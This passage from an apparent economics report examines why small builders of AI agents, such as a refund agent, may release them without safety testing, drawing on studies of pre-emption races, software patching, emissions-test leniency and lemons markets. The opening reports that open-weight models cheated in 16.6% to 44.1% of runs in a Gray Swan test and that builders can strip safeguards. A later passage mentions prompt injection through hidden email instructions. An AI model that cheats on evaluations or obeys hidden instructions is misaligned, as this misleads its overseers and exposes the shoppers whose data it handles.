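A builder can avoid a supplier's control by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. No supplier can then suspend the agent, and the builder can remove safeguards that get in its way. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. They all did worse than the leading seven models but better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose suppliers could cut off a builder's access.

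## How a rival's speed changes the decision

Builders who rent the same model start with similar abilities, so releasing first may gain a builder only a few weeks' lead. The common explanation for untested agents assumes that this lead is worth skipping tests for. Economists study this as pre-emption, in which a firm moves early to keep a rival from moving first.

### How a race uses up the time for testing

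Suppose the refund company and one rival are preparing similar agents for the same shops. The figures here are invented. If the founders knew nobody could release before them, they would test for four months and earn $120,000. Releasing a worse agent after one month would earn them $70,000. Whoever comes second also earns only $70,000, because most shops keep the first agent they install.

If the rival plans to release after four months, the founders do better by releasing a week sooner, which earns them nearly $120,000 instead of $70,000. The rival can foresee this and plan to release a week before that. The planned date keeps getting earlier until it reaches one month, when coming first is worth no more than coming second. By then the race has cut three months of testing, and the winner earns $50,000 less than if it could have waited safely.

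Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of pre-emption makes two firms' profits equal, as it does here. They also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait until a later date without either having a reason to move first.

Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, modeled two firms whose products improve the longer they delay release. In their model, the firms can race to release first. Alternatively, one may release a lower-quality product early and have the market to itself for a while, while the other keeps developing and ends up earning more.

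Suppose the example stays the same, except that the second company to release earns $130,000 because shops readily switch to a better agent. Neither company then wants to release before the other, and the one that goes first can take its full four months. According to Dutta and colleagues, a race becomes likely again if customers can't easily leave the first product, if imitation is slow, or if buyers' tastes are too similar to support two different products.

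People hurry when the first to act takes everything. In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose when to seize an investment whose value kept changing. The first to invest collected the value minus a private cost, and the others got nothing. People facing competitors invested at a much lower value than people without them. An earlier version of the paper (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) reports 72 participants. None of them had a safety decision to make, so the experiment doesn't show whether competition also makes people careless.

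### Whether an agent's lead lasts

A refund agent's lead probably doesn't last long. Shops can switch agents with little work, and a rival can subscribe to the agent, see how it handles awkward cases, and write similar instructions for the same model.

*Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models a market in which one firm pays to develop a product and a second pays to imitate it. If imitation is expensive, the first firm can expect a long time alone in the market, so both race to be first. If imitation is cheap, each would rather let the other go first, so both wait. In the drug industry, the paper's example, competitors can copy many medicines cheaply unless a patent stops them, but they can't work out how to make a vaccine by examining the finished product.

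The refund agent has more in common with an unpatented medicine. If it would cost the founders $100,000 to learn which refund rules work but only $10,000 to copy a rival's, they would gain by letting the rival release first. But they can wait only while their money lasts. With six months left, they may have to release first even if they expect others to copy them. Their shortage of money would then determine the release date, although an outsider might well blame competition.

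Some advantages are harder to copy. A builder who has handled 50,000 real emails has collected odd cases that a newcomer lacks, and shops may trust an agent that has served their neighbours for a year. Pre-emption is more plausible where such advantages matter, but nobody appears to have measured how long they last for small agent builders.

The founders also need a reason to think someone could overtake them. If their nearest competitor is a year behind, they can take their four months. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can pre-empt rivals, unless a firm that is behind can leap into the lead. New models probably make such leaps more common among agent builders. When a supplier releases a better model, a latecomer can build on it at once, while an established builder has to repeat its old tests.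 This keeps latecomers in the contest but makes any lead less valuable, because the next model may erase it.

### The race experiment

Founders who overestimate the value of a lead will hurry anyway, so it helps to know how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 471 people recruited online, 338 of whom were included in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing the other for "technological supremacy".

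In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

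A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by its group's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winning company that had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

The paper's formulas give the average number of points a player would earn if neither player ever changed their choice.

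| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe opponent | Safe against an Unsafe opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risks, both players do much better if both stay Safe. But a player whose opponent always chooses Safe can win by half a step by choosing Unsafe just once. In nine rounds at a maximum risk of 60%, this carries a risk of less than 7% and earns about 103 points on average.

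Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

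Members of the 10% group chose Unsafe about 64% of the time. The difference is hard to interpret because the researchers added this group later and the groups differed in other ways. For example, 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the level of risk had no statistically significant effect.

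The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which was not part of the preregistered plan. The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the preregistered type of model, which accounts for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

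The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests, and it doesn't show that falling behind generally makes people less careful. In one of the simpler models, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, although this could easily be chance. In the most detailed model, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the same model's estimates point the other way.

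### What a game without customers or victims can show

The experiment helps separate the causes of untested releases because its participants were not about to run out of money and their choices could not hurt anyone outside the game. If they still answered an opponent's Unsafe choice with one of their own, rivalry can encourage risk even when neither of those causes is present. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this pattern does not prove cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

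The experiment cannot show how much risk competition adds, because every participant had a rival. The unsafe option paid more in every round, so people playing alone might have chosen it just as often. A better test would have some participants play alone with the same choices and payments, and win the prize by reaching a fixed number of steps. Nobody appears to have made this kind of comparison for safety, though *Preemption Games* made one for haste.

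The game also has no customers, so a company can't win business by being careful. The setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and only if that player wins or ties. In the most extreme case, a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy in the paper's simplified model is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, this keeps the player half a step behind, so the player loses and avoids any setback. A refund company's agent, however, can still leak addresses even if the company loses its race.

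Participants could see after each round whether their opponent had chosen Safe or Unsafe, but founders usually see only that a rival has launched. The rival may have skipped its tests, or it may have run thousands of automated attacks in an afternoon. A founder who wrongly assumes the rival skipped its tests could then cut back on testing to keep up.

Sharing test results would not necessarily slow a race. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, model firms that each hold uncertain evidence about the same risky project. If the firms are alike and the first to invest takes everything, racing eliminates the whole gain whether or not the evidence is public. Secrecy can even encourage caution, because founders who see a rival hold back a finished agent may suspect that the rival has found a fault they missed, and check their own agent more carefully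 before releasing it.

### When the stronger product waits

Even a firm with a finished product can gain by releasing after its rival. In the model by Harutyunyan and Narasimhan, some customers wait for the later product instead of buying the first. The two firms then compete less for the same customers, so both can charge more. Releasing later is profitable if the market is growing fast enough and the products differ enough for some customers to prefer the later one.

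In an article for Imperial Business School, Harutyunyan gives the example of Sony, which brought the PlayStation to the United States four months after Sega's Saturn. Harutyunyan also writes that a firm with a similar product should enter before about a third of consumers are ready to buy. The PlayStation example fits the model but does not prove that Sony delayed for this reason.

If one product is moderately better, its maker may wait while the weaker product enters early, because customers are more willing to wait for the better one. This contrasts with Arora, Caulkins and Telang's two-firm model, in which competition brings the more valuable product out sooner. If the gap in quality is small, either product may come out first. If the gap is very large, both firms release early, because few customers would wait for the weaker product and the stronger firm would gain little from reducing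 competition with such a weak rival.

A three-person company could therefore release early for different reasons. It might go first while a somewhat better-known competitor waits, or both might rush if the competitor is a giant. The founders are also poorly placed to wait, because customers will wait only for a product they have heard of.

The model doesn't cover how a firm uses the extra time. Both products are already finished, so the firm could spend the months on advertising. But if waiting costs nothing, testing is much easier to justify. Delay made up most of the cost of testing in the refund company's earlier calculation, and without it the founders would gain by testing.

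### The claim about large developers

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states in a heading that competition intensifies the trade-off between speed and safety, but it is more cautious in the text that follows. There it says that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", for example by losing market share while they delay a model for more testing. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although there is little evidence on how well these work over the long term.

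A rival's speed may change the decision, but the evidence is weaker than this section's heading suggests. Theory predicts a race only under certain conditions. *Preemption Games* found that players rushed when the winner took everything, and the 2026 race experiment had no comparison group without a rival. Bengio and colleagues treat harm to third parties as a separate problem from competition.

Their report is mainly about the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. If such a system is also expensive to imitate, its developer has more reason to race than the refund company, whose agent a rival could copy in weeks. The claim may therefore be right about large developers but a poor guide to small ones.

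Recent models of AI races also concern the large developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into a preference for earlier rewards, the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest itself. It describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. If the risk is low, the firms can keep racing forever, but a high enough risk rules out racing. Small builders lack this restraint. If the refund company's agent leaks a customer list, its rival is unharmed and may gain some of the shops that leave.

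## Whether more competitors mean less security

The refund company has faced one rival so far, but anybody with a model subscription and a free agent framework can start a competing company. If ten companies sell refund agents instead of two, each has more reason to offer shops something better but less revenue to pay for it. Studies of software security differ on which effect is larger. In one, companies with fewer competitors patched flaws sooner, and in another, companies with more competitors did.

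### Ten firms doing the same work

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, models firms that give away similar products, such as web browsers, and compete for users on security alone. Each firm earns the same amount from every user, for example through advertising. Some users are loyal and never switch. The others divide among the firms in proportion to security, so a firm whose product is twice as secure as a rival's attracts twice as many of them. A firm's profit is

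a × [b + (1 − B) × s/S] − f × s²/2

Here a is the revenue per user, which is also the revenue of the whole market because the model sets the total number of users to one. The share of users loyal to this firm is b, and the share loyal to any firm is B. The firm's level of security is s, and S is the sum of all the firms' levels. The last term is the fixed cost of security, which rises with f.

The firm keeps adding security until a small improvement costs as much as it earns. Per unit of security, the improvement costs f × s and earns a × (1 − B) × (S − s)/S². If n firms all choose the same level, S equals n × s, and setting the cost equal to the earnings gives

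s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/f]

The table applies this formula to an invented market in which shops pay a total of $1.2 million a year for refund agents, no shop is loyal, and a/f is 1.

| Firms | Security of each product | Revenue per firm | Security spending per firm | Total security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1,200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | $600,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
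| 10 | 0.30 | $120,000 | $54,000 | $540,000 |
| 50 | 0.14 | $24,000 | $11,760 | $588,000 |

In the model, a monopolist spends nothing on security because everyone needs the product and can't get it elsewhere. A second firm raises security from zero to 0.50, and each further firm lowers it. Total spending keeps rising, from a/4 with two firms to 0.45a with ten, but each firm pays separately for the same work. If one firm spent the ten firms' combined $540,000 on a single product, that product's security would be 0.95.

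Each of the ten firms spends 45% of its revenue on security, compared with 25% when there are only two, so rivalry doesn't make them neglect it. Their products are less secure because each firm earns a fifth as much and the cost of security is fixed. If the market also grew fivefold, to $6 million, each of the ten would earn $600,000, as the two did before. Replacing a with 5a in the formula then gives a security level of 0.67, higher than the two firms reached in the smaller market.

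The effect of new competitors therefore depends on whether they divide existing customers or bring in new ones. Because the agent market is young, they probably do both.

Loyal users also weaken a firm's reason to invest. If 64% of users never switched, two firms would each choose a level of 0.30, the same as ten firms with no loyal users. The model leaves out prices and harm to outsiders, and it assumes that users can see how secure each product is.

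### Browser patches from 2007 to 2016

Jo tested the model on 586 web browser vulnerabilities discovered and patched between January 2007 and December 2016. They came from three research programmes that find flaws, or pay outsiders to find them, and then notify the publisher privately. Jo measured the time from that notice to the patch, which averaged 100 days.

Jo measured market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, in two ways. One was the number of browsers with more than 0.5% of users, which ranged from four to eight. The other was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. The index is 0.20 for five firms with equal shares (5 × 0.2²), 0.25 for four, and 1 for a monopolist.

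Publishers released patches about five days sooner when they had one fewer competitor. Using the index instead, the estimate is about four to six days sooner for a change equivalent to going from five equal firms to four. Both estimates account for the severity and type of the flaw, the age of the software, the publisher and a general trend towards faster patching. The true effect of one competitor could be anywhere from about one day to ten.

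According to Jo, having fewer rivals sped up patching less for dominant publishers than for others, as the model predicts for a firm with many loyal users. The evidence for this is shaky, because the difference is statistically significant in only one type of regression, and in that regression more severe flaws appear to take longer to patch, contrary to Jo's main results.

About three-quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the data mostly show how quickly one rich company responded as the number of other browsers changed. Anything else that changed at Microsoft in those years could have affected the result.

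Other factors seem to have mattered more than the number of rivals. Browsers with an open-source engine received patches more than 15 days sooner. Patches also came about 50 days sooner when the flaw became public on schedule. Jo takes this as evidence that disclosure puts pressure on publishers, but the earlier patches may partly explain the disclosure, because the programmes normally disclose a flaw once its patch is out.

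Jo's *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024) reaches the same conclusion using patches from 2009 to 2018. The working paper's sample includes eight of those years, so the article is not independent confirmation.

### Rivals with the same flaw

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that competition made companies patch sooner. The study used data on many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003. Several companies' products can contain the same flaw, for instance because they use the same component, and the researchers compared flaws shared by different numbers of companies.

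In an early workshop version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) estimates that competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, though the final estimates may differ. The threat of disclosure brought it forward by about 24 more days. When one company issues a patch, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw and then attack the customers of companies that have not yet fixed it. Companies that share a flaw face this threat even if they aren't rivals.

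The 52 days can't be directly compared with Jo's five days because the two studies measured different things. Jo estimated the effect of adding one more browser to the market, whatever flaws it had. In the earlier study, rivals had the same flaw at the same time, so customers could see that one supplier had fixed it while another had not.

Small agent builders often share flaws because they share models and frameworks. Suppose somebody publishes a sentence that makes a popular model obey instructions hidden in emails. The refund company and its rivals are all exposed on the same day, and a shop can ask each of them what it has done about the problem. A company that sells an appointment-booking agent for dentists isn't a rival, but if it publishes a fix first, thieves may learn of the attack from the fix. These pressures to fix a shared flaw don't apply to a flaw in the founders' own refund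 tool, because no other company has that flaw.

Shared models also make the market more concentrated than the number of builders suggests. Geer, Jardine and Leverett argue in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* that as the internet concentrates around a few hubs, cyber risk moves to those hubs and the danger of widespread failure grows. If fifty refund agents competing for the same shops all run on one model, a single weakness in that model could affect them all.

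The workshop paper also reports that companies with larger sales patched faster, with 10% higher sales associated with a patch about 2.5 days earlier. A patch is a fixed cost, so a company with more customers to protect may find it easier to justify. In Jo's results, however, the largest publishers appeared to patch more slowly when they dominated the market. The refund company is far from dominating its market. If larger sales also lead small builders to patch faster, new rivals could slow the founders' repairs by taking their customers, even though being compared with those rivals would give the founders a reason to hurry.

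### Products with a price

Browsers are free, whereas the refund company charges a subscription. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2024) shows that how a firm earns its money can change how competition affects security. In the model, hackers prefer to attack firms with many customers, which gives customers a reason to avoid popular firms. Better security weakens that reason, so price cuts win more customers, and firms compete harder on price and earn less. Two competing firms that charge for their products therefore always choose less security than would be best for society. Firms funded by advertising have no price to cut, so they use better security to take users from rivals and may even spend too much on it.

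If every cost and loss in the model is set to one and half the customers can judge security, two firms that charge a price would each fix 37% of their vulnerabilities, compared with a best level of 60%. A monopolist whose customers value the product highly enough would choose the best level for its market, because it could charge them for the extra safety, whereas Jo's monopolist spends nothing. Adding a second firm therefore lowers security in this model, though further firms can raise it again. In Jo's model, security rises with the second firm and falls as more enter.

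Competition can also increase when customers find it easier to switch, even if the number of firms stays the same. In de Cornière and Taylor's basic model with prices, this doesn't change security. When switching is easier, a safer product attracts more customers, but each customer pays less, and the two effects cancel out.

The pricing effect is probably weak for the refund company, because a builder with twenty shops is too small for anyone to worry that its popularity makes it a target. The founders would still have another reason to invest too little in security, because customers bear part of the loss from an attack.

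### Customers who want leniency

Some customers prefer the less safe product. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state licenses private businesses, such as garages, to run the tests, and it sets the price, so they can't compete by charging less. The owner wants the car to pass, but the pollution from a car that should have failed harms other people. A garage that fails a car can also lose future repair work. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

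Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. 93% of cars passed anyway, so one more competitor let through about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

The researchers checked whether competition itself raised pass rates, since stations in busy areas might have tested cleaner cars or learned tricks from their neighbours. They looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department, and so can't lose customers to nearby garages. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of stations around them. Nearby competitors also made almost no difference for cars from model year 2001 onwards, for which stricter rules had made the test harder to manipulate.

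New stations had more to fear from losing customers, since 40% of them closed within a year. With each additional competitor, pass rates rose about four times as much at new stations as at established ones. But new stations were stricter where they had no competitors nearby, with a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than that of established stations. On these estimates, they became the more lenient group only with five or more competitors.

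Bennett and colleagues describe similar behaviour in other industries. When a third credit-rating agency entered the bond market, ratings rose, which benefited the companies that paid for them. Liver-transplant centres that faced competition exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list.

Shops could put the same kind of pressure on the refund company. A shop might ask the founders to let the agent read every customer's record, so that it can answer more questions, or to stop asking staff to approve refunds. The founders could refuse if they had no competitors, but with nine, they know that one of them will probably agree. Competition does damage here because much of the harm from a leak would fall on shoppers. If a leak harmed the shop as much as it harmed them, the shop would have less reason to ask.

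Researchers could adapt the emissions study to agents by comparing builders who sell agents with teams that build them for their own employees. Like the police department's testing station, these in-house teams don't compete with outside builders for users. If the sellers test less in crowded categories, and in-house teams working on the same kinds of agent do not, competition would be a likely cause.

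### Safety that wins customers

Competition tends to improve quality when customers want quality and can recognise it. Jo lists earlier studies of airlines, banks, hotels and legal services, all of which found that more competition led to better quality. The airline study looked at punctuality, which passengers can easily judge.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study with similar findings about safety, in which firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that engaged in misconduct later performed worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only for those under competitive pressure. This makes sense because customers can punish a firm by leaving only if they can switch to a competitor.

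Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, examined about 200 data breaches at American hospitals between 2006 and 2011 and found more breaches in areas with more competition. Going from five equal-sized hospitals to four was associated with about 25% fewer breaches. They suggest that hospitals with more competitors move money from data protection, which patients can't easily judge, to things that patients notice. In support, they found that hospitals in competitive areas were more likely to train young doctors and to have links with a medical school.

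Much of that 25% could simply reflect the number of hospitals in each area. An area with four hospitals has 20% fewer than an area with five, so it might have about 20% fewer breaches even if each hospital protected its data equally well. The researchers allowed for the total number of beds and the population, but not for the number of hospitals. When they analysed hospitals individually and allowed for other differences between them, the effect of competition was no longer statistically significant. The explanation is plausible, but this study supports it less strongly than the emissions study supports the effect of leniency.

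*Understanding the relationship between data breaches and hospital advertising expenditures* (2019) found that hospitals' annual advertising spending was 64% higher after a breach. This fits the idea that hospitals spend on what patients can see, although the study doesn't show whether they also spent more on security.

Kolfal, Patterson and Yeo model two rivals in *Market Impact on IT Security Spending* and find that their best level of security spending depends heavily on how customers react to an incident. If the refund company leaks addresses and its shops move to a competitor, each builder gains by being the safer one. But if the leak persuades shops to give up on refund agents altogether, the competitor loses business too. Each builder's testing then partly benefits the other, so both have less reason to pay for it.

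*Harnessing Market Incentives to Improve Cybersecurity Outcomes for Firms and Consumers* (Lam and Seifert, 2023) quotes an assessment that in many sectors neither strong consumer pressure nor competitive advantage has yet become a reason to manage cyber risk.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Competition pushed companies towards whatever won customers, which was punctuality for airlines and leniency for garages. Fast patching could win customers when several suppliers had the same flaw and some were visibly slower to fix it. Jo's browser result fits this pattern less well, and the division of users among more firms may explain it better.

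Competition would probably encourage the refund company to invest in task evaluations more than in red-teaming, partly because evaluations speed up the move to a new model. Shops also notice when an agent refuses legitimate claims, but they can't easily tell that it is vulnerable to prompt injection until a thief exploits the weakness.

A crowded market doesn't always create this pressure. In a model by Thanassoulis, an economist at Warwick Business School, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to newcomers by specialising. If the founders built an agent only for furniture shops, where a refund may involve collecting a sofa, they might have few close competitors even if hundreds of companies sold refund agents.

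### What patching speed leaves out

Jo, like Arora and colleagues, judges security by how quickly a company repairs a flaw, which reveals little about how much the company tested before release. Suppose one builder tests carefully, releases an agent with 10 flaws and takes 100 days to patch each. Another skips the tests, releases an agent with 40 flaws and takes 50 days to patch each. The second builder patches twice as fast, but its customers are exposed to 2,000 flaw-days (40 × 50), compared with 1,000 (10 × 100) for the first builder's customers.

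Such a builder may be common, since *Sell First, Fix Later* links heavy investment in patching to early, buggier release. The faster patching that Arora and colleagues found under competition could therefore have come with less testing before release, and the slower patching in Jo's data could have come with more testing. To find out, researchers would need to know how many flaws each product had when it went on sale.

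Jo's data also include only flaws that the publisher eventually patched. If a company ignored a report altogether, the flaw would be missing from the sample instead of counting as a very long delay.

Companies' patching speeds also differ by far more than the few days that Jo attributes to a competitor. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) examined publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 2009 to 2024. The median time to a patch was under five days for some organisations, including prominent open-source providers, and between 2,000 and 4,000 days for others, often commercial software vendors. The study groups flaws by the organisation that assigned their catalogue numbers, which is not always the company that made the software, so these medians are a rough guide to any one company's speed.

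Patching a few days sooner may also protect customers less than it once did. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record, and that researchers fear attackers will soon exploit flaws much faster than organisations can patch them. If an attacker needs only two days to exploit a flaw, a patch that takes 95 days is hardly better than one that takes 100, and it matters more whether the builder found the flaw before release.

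Patching speed is an especially poor measure of security for small builders, because it is measured only from when somebody reports a flaw. The browser publishers in Jo's data had professional researchers looking for flaws, some of them for a reward, whereas the refund company has twenty shops whose staff are busy selling things. A flaw that nobody reports has no patching time, so data like Jo's would omit it however many competitors the company had.

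## What buyers can see of an agent's safety

Customers can't see a flaw that nobody has reported. A shop comparing two refund agents can see their prices, their features and perhaps how each one answers a few sample emails, but not whether a builder spent a week attacking its agent before release. If careful builders can't show shops that they did this testing, they may be unable to charge for it.

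### A tested agent and an untested one

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes this problem with the example of used cars, some of which are "lemons" that keep breaking down. The owner knows whether a car is a lemon but a buyer doesn't, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which leaves mostly lemons for sale. Economists call any market that works this way a market for lemons.

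Suppose an untested refund agent costs its builder $250 a month per shop to supply. (These figures are invented.) A tested one costs $375, because a $30,000 testing programme, repeated every year and spread over twenty shops, adds $125. A shop would pay up to $500 a month for an agent it knew to be tested, but only $300 for an untested one, whose extra mistakes would cost the shop $200 a month. If shops know only the share of agents that builders have tested, g, they will pay up to

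300 + 200 × g

| Share of agents tested | Price | Profit per shop, tested agent | Profit per shop, untested agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $460 | $85 | $210 |
| 60% | $420 | $45 | $170 |
| 37.5% | $375 | $0 | $125 |
| 20% | $340 | –$35 | $90 |

Builders stop selling tested agents when the price falls below $375, which happens once they have tested fewer than 37.5% of agents. The price then drops to $300 and only untested agents remain, even though shops would have paid $500 for a tested one. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) gives a similar example with cars. Good cars are worth $2,000 to buyers and $1,600 to their owners, while lemons are worth $1,000 to buyers. Owners stop selling good cars once more than 40% of cars are lemons.

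A builder with 2,000 shops wouldn't have to leave, because the same tests would add only $1.25 a month per shop. But it could save $30,000 a year by dropping them without the shops knowing.

Unlike the owner of a used car, a builder chooses the quality of what it sells. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge by average quality, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers. Suppose two builders serve the market, with twenty shops each. If both test, each earns $125 a month per shop. If one stops testing, the price falls to $400 for both, so the one that stopped earns $150 and the other earns $25. If neither tests, each earns $50. Each builder therefore earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn $50 instead of $125.

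A builder with no rival would test, because shops would be judging its agent alone. In this example, adding a second builder ends testing, even though neither builder is short of money and the mistakes hurt only the shops that bought the agent. This supports the claim that competition makes safety worse, but only when buyers can't see how safe an agent is. If shops could tell which agents were tested, a builder would earn up to $125 by testing and $50 by not testing, so both would have a reason to test.

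### Where the lemons argument can fail

In the lemons argument, shops never find out which kind of agent they bought. In practice, a shop that pays by the month will notice wrong refunds within weeks and can cancel, but it gets no such warning that the agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. The lemons problem is therefore worse for security than for everyday reliability.

Shops must also have a realistic idea of the average. If they wrongly believed that every builder tests, they would pay $500 for any agent. The tested agent would stay on the market, but its builder would earn $125 a month per shop while a careless rival earned $250.

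The example also assumes that builders can charge what the average agent is worth. If builders who don't test undercut one another until the price approaches their cost of $250, builders whose tested agents cost them $375 can't stay in the market, however common testing was at first.

Finally, better information only helps if the shop itself bears enough of the harm from an agent's mistakes. Suppose $120 of the $200 in extra harm falls on shoppers, for example through leaked addresses. A tested agent is then worth only $80 a month more to the shop, less than the $125 that testing costs, so shops would choose the untested agent even if they knew everything about both.

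In Akerlof's most extreme example, no cars sell. Their quality is spread evenly from worthless to excellent, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At any price p, owners offer only the cars worth less than p to them. The average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay p. People do buy agents, so this example doesn't describe the agent market. Buyers may be able to judge some of an agent's quality, find an untested agent good enough, or overestimate what they are getting.

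### What prominent developers publish

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for publicly available information about 30 prominent agents. They began with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that people could use without programming skills. An agent also had to be important, meaning that it had 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or its developer appeared on certain lists of leading AI companies, such as the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

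The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using public information available on December 31, 2025. A second person checked every entry, and developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields covered safety, including guardrails, test results and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries in these fields were empty. For 25 agents, the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Four agents had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than just its underlying model. Agents for business customers had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat agents.

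A developer with an empty entry in the AI Agent Index may still have tested its agent. The index lists no guardrails for *Browser Use*, but the later study of 157 open-source projects found tests of the agent's site restrictions in its public code. A programmer could find those tests, but a shop owner comparing products probably wouldn't look.

The index also provides no direct evidence about small builders. It would have excluded the refund agent, however famous, because the agent does only one kind of work, and Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller agents may follow different patterns. But the index shows that large developers often publish little about safety too, and a lack of money can't explain that when a company is worth more than $1 billion.

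Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers deal with safety by pointing to the underlying language model. The refund company could do the same by advertising its supplier's name. The claim would be true, but a shop couldn't tell from it whether the founders had tested the $100 limit.

### Why careful builders may stay silent

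If proving quality were free, nearly every seller would do it. Autor calls this the "full disclosure principle". Sellers of above-average goods prove their quality first. Buyers then realise that the remaining goods are worse than they had thought and offer less for them, which gives the best of the remaining sellers a reason to prove their quality too. This continues until only the worst seller is left, who has nothing to gain from proof.

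When sellers must pay to prove quality, some stay out of the market. In Autor's example, a buyer values a painting at 50% more than its owner does, and an appraisal costs $5,000. Only owners who value their paintings at $10,000 or more can recover the fee, so the other paintings don't sell.

Proof is another fixed cost for an agent builder. Suppose an independent report that shops would trust costs $24,000 a year. That would add $100 a month per shop for the refund company, bringing the cost of a tested agent with proof to $475. Selling it for $500 would earn the founders $25 a month per shop, half of what they could earn with an untested agent. They would need at least 23 shops to earn more with testing and proof than with an untested agent. A builder with 2,000 shops would pay only $1 a month per shop for the report.

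This cost can't explain why large developers don't publish safety results. They may worry that the results would help attackers or that customers would misread them. The principle also depends on buyers treating missing results as a bad sign. When 25 of 30 well-known agents come without safety results, a shop has little reason to think worse of a small builder that publishes none.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

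Business customers often ask for a security certificate instead, such as a SOC 2 report. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, designed this type of report, in which an independent accountant examines the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data and systems. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over several months.

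ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must identify its risks, choose controls for them and keep reviewing both. An outside auditor checks that it does.

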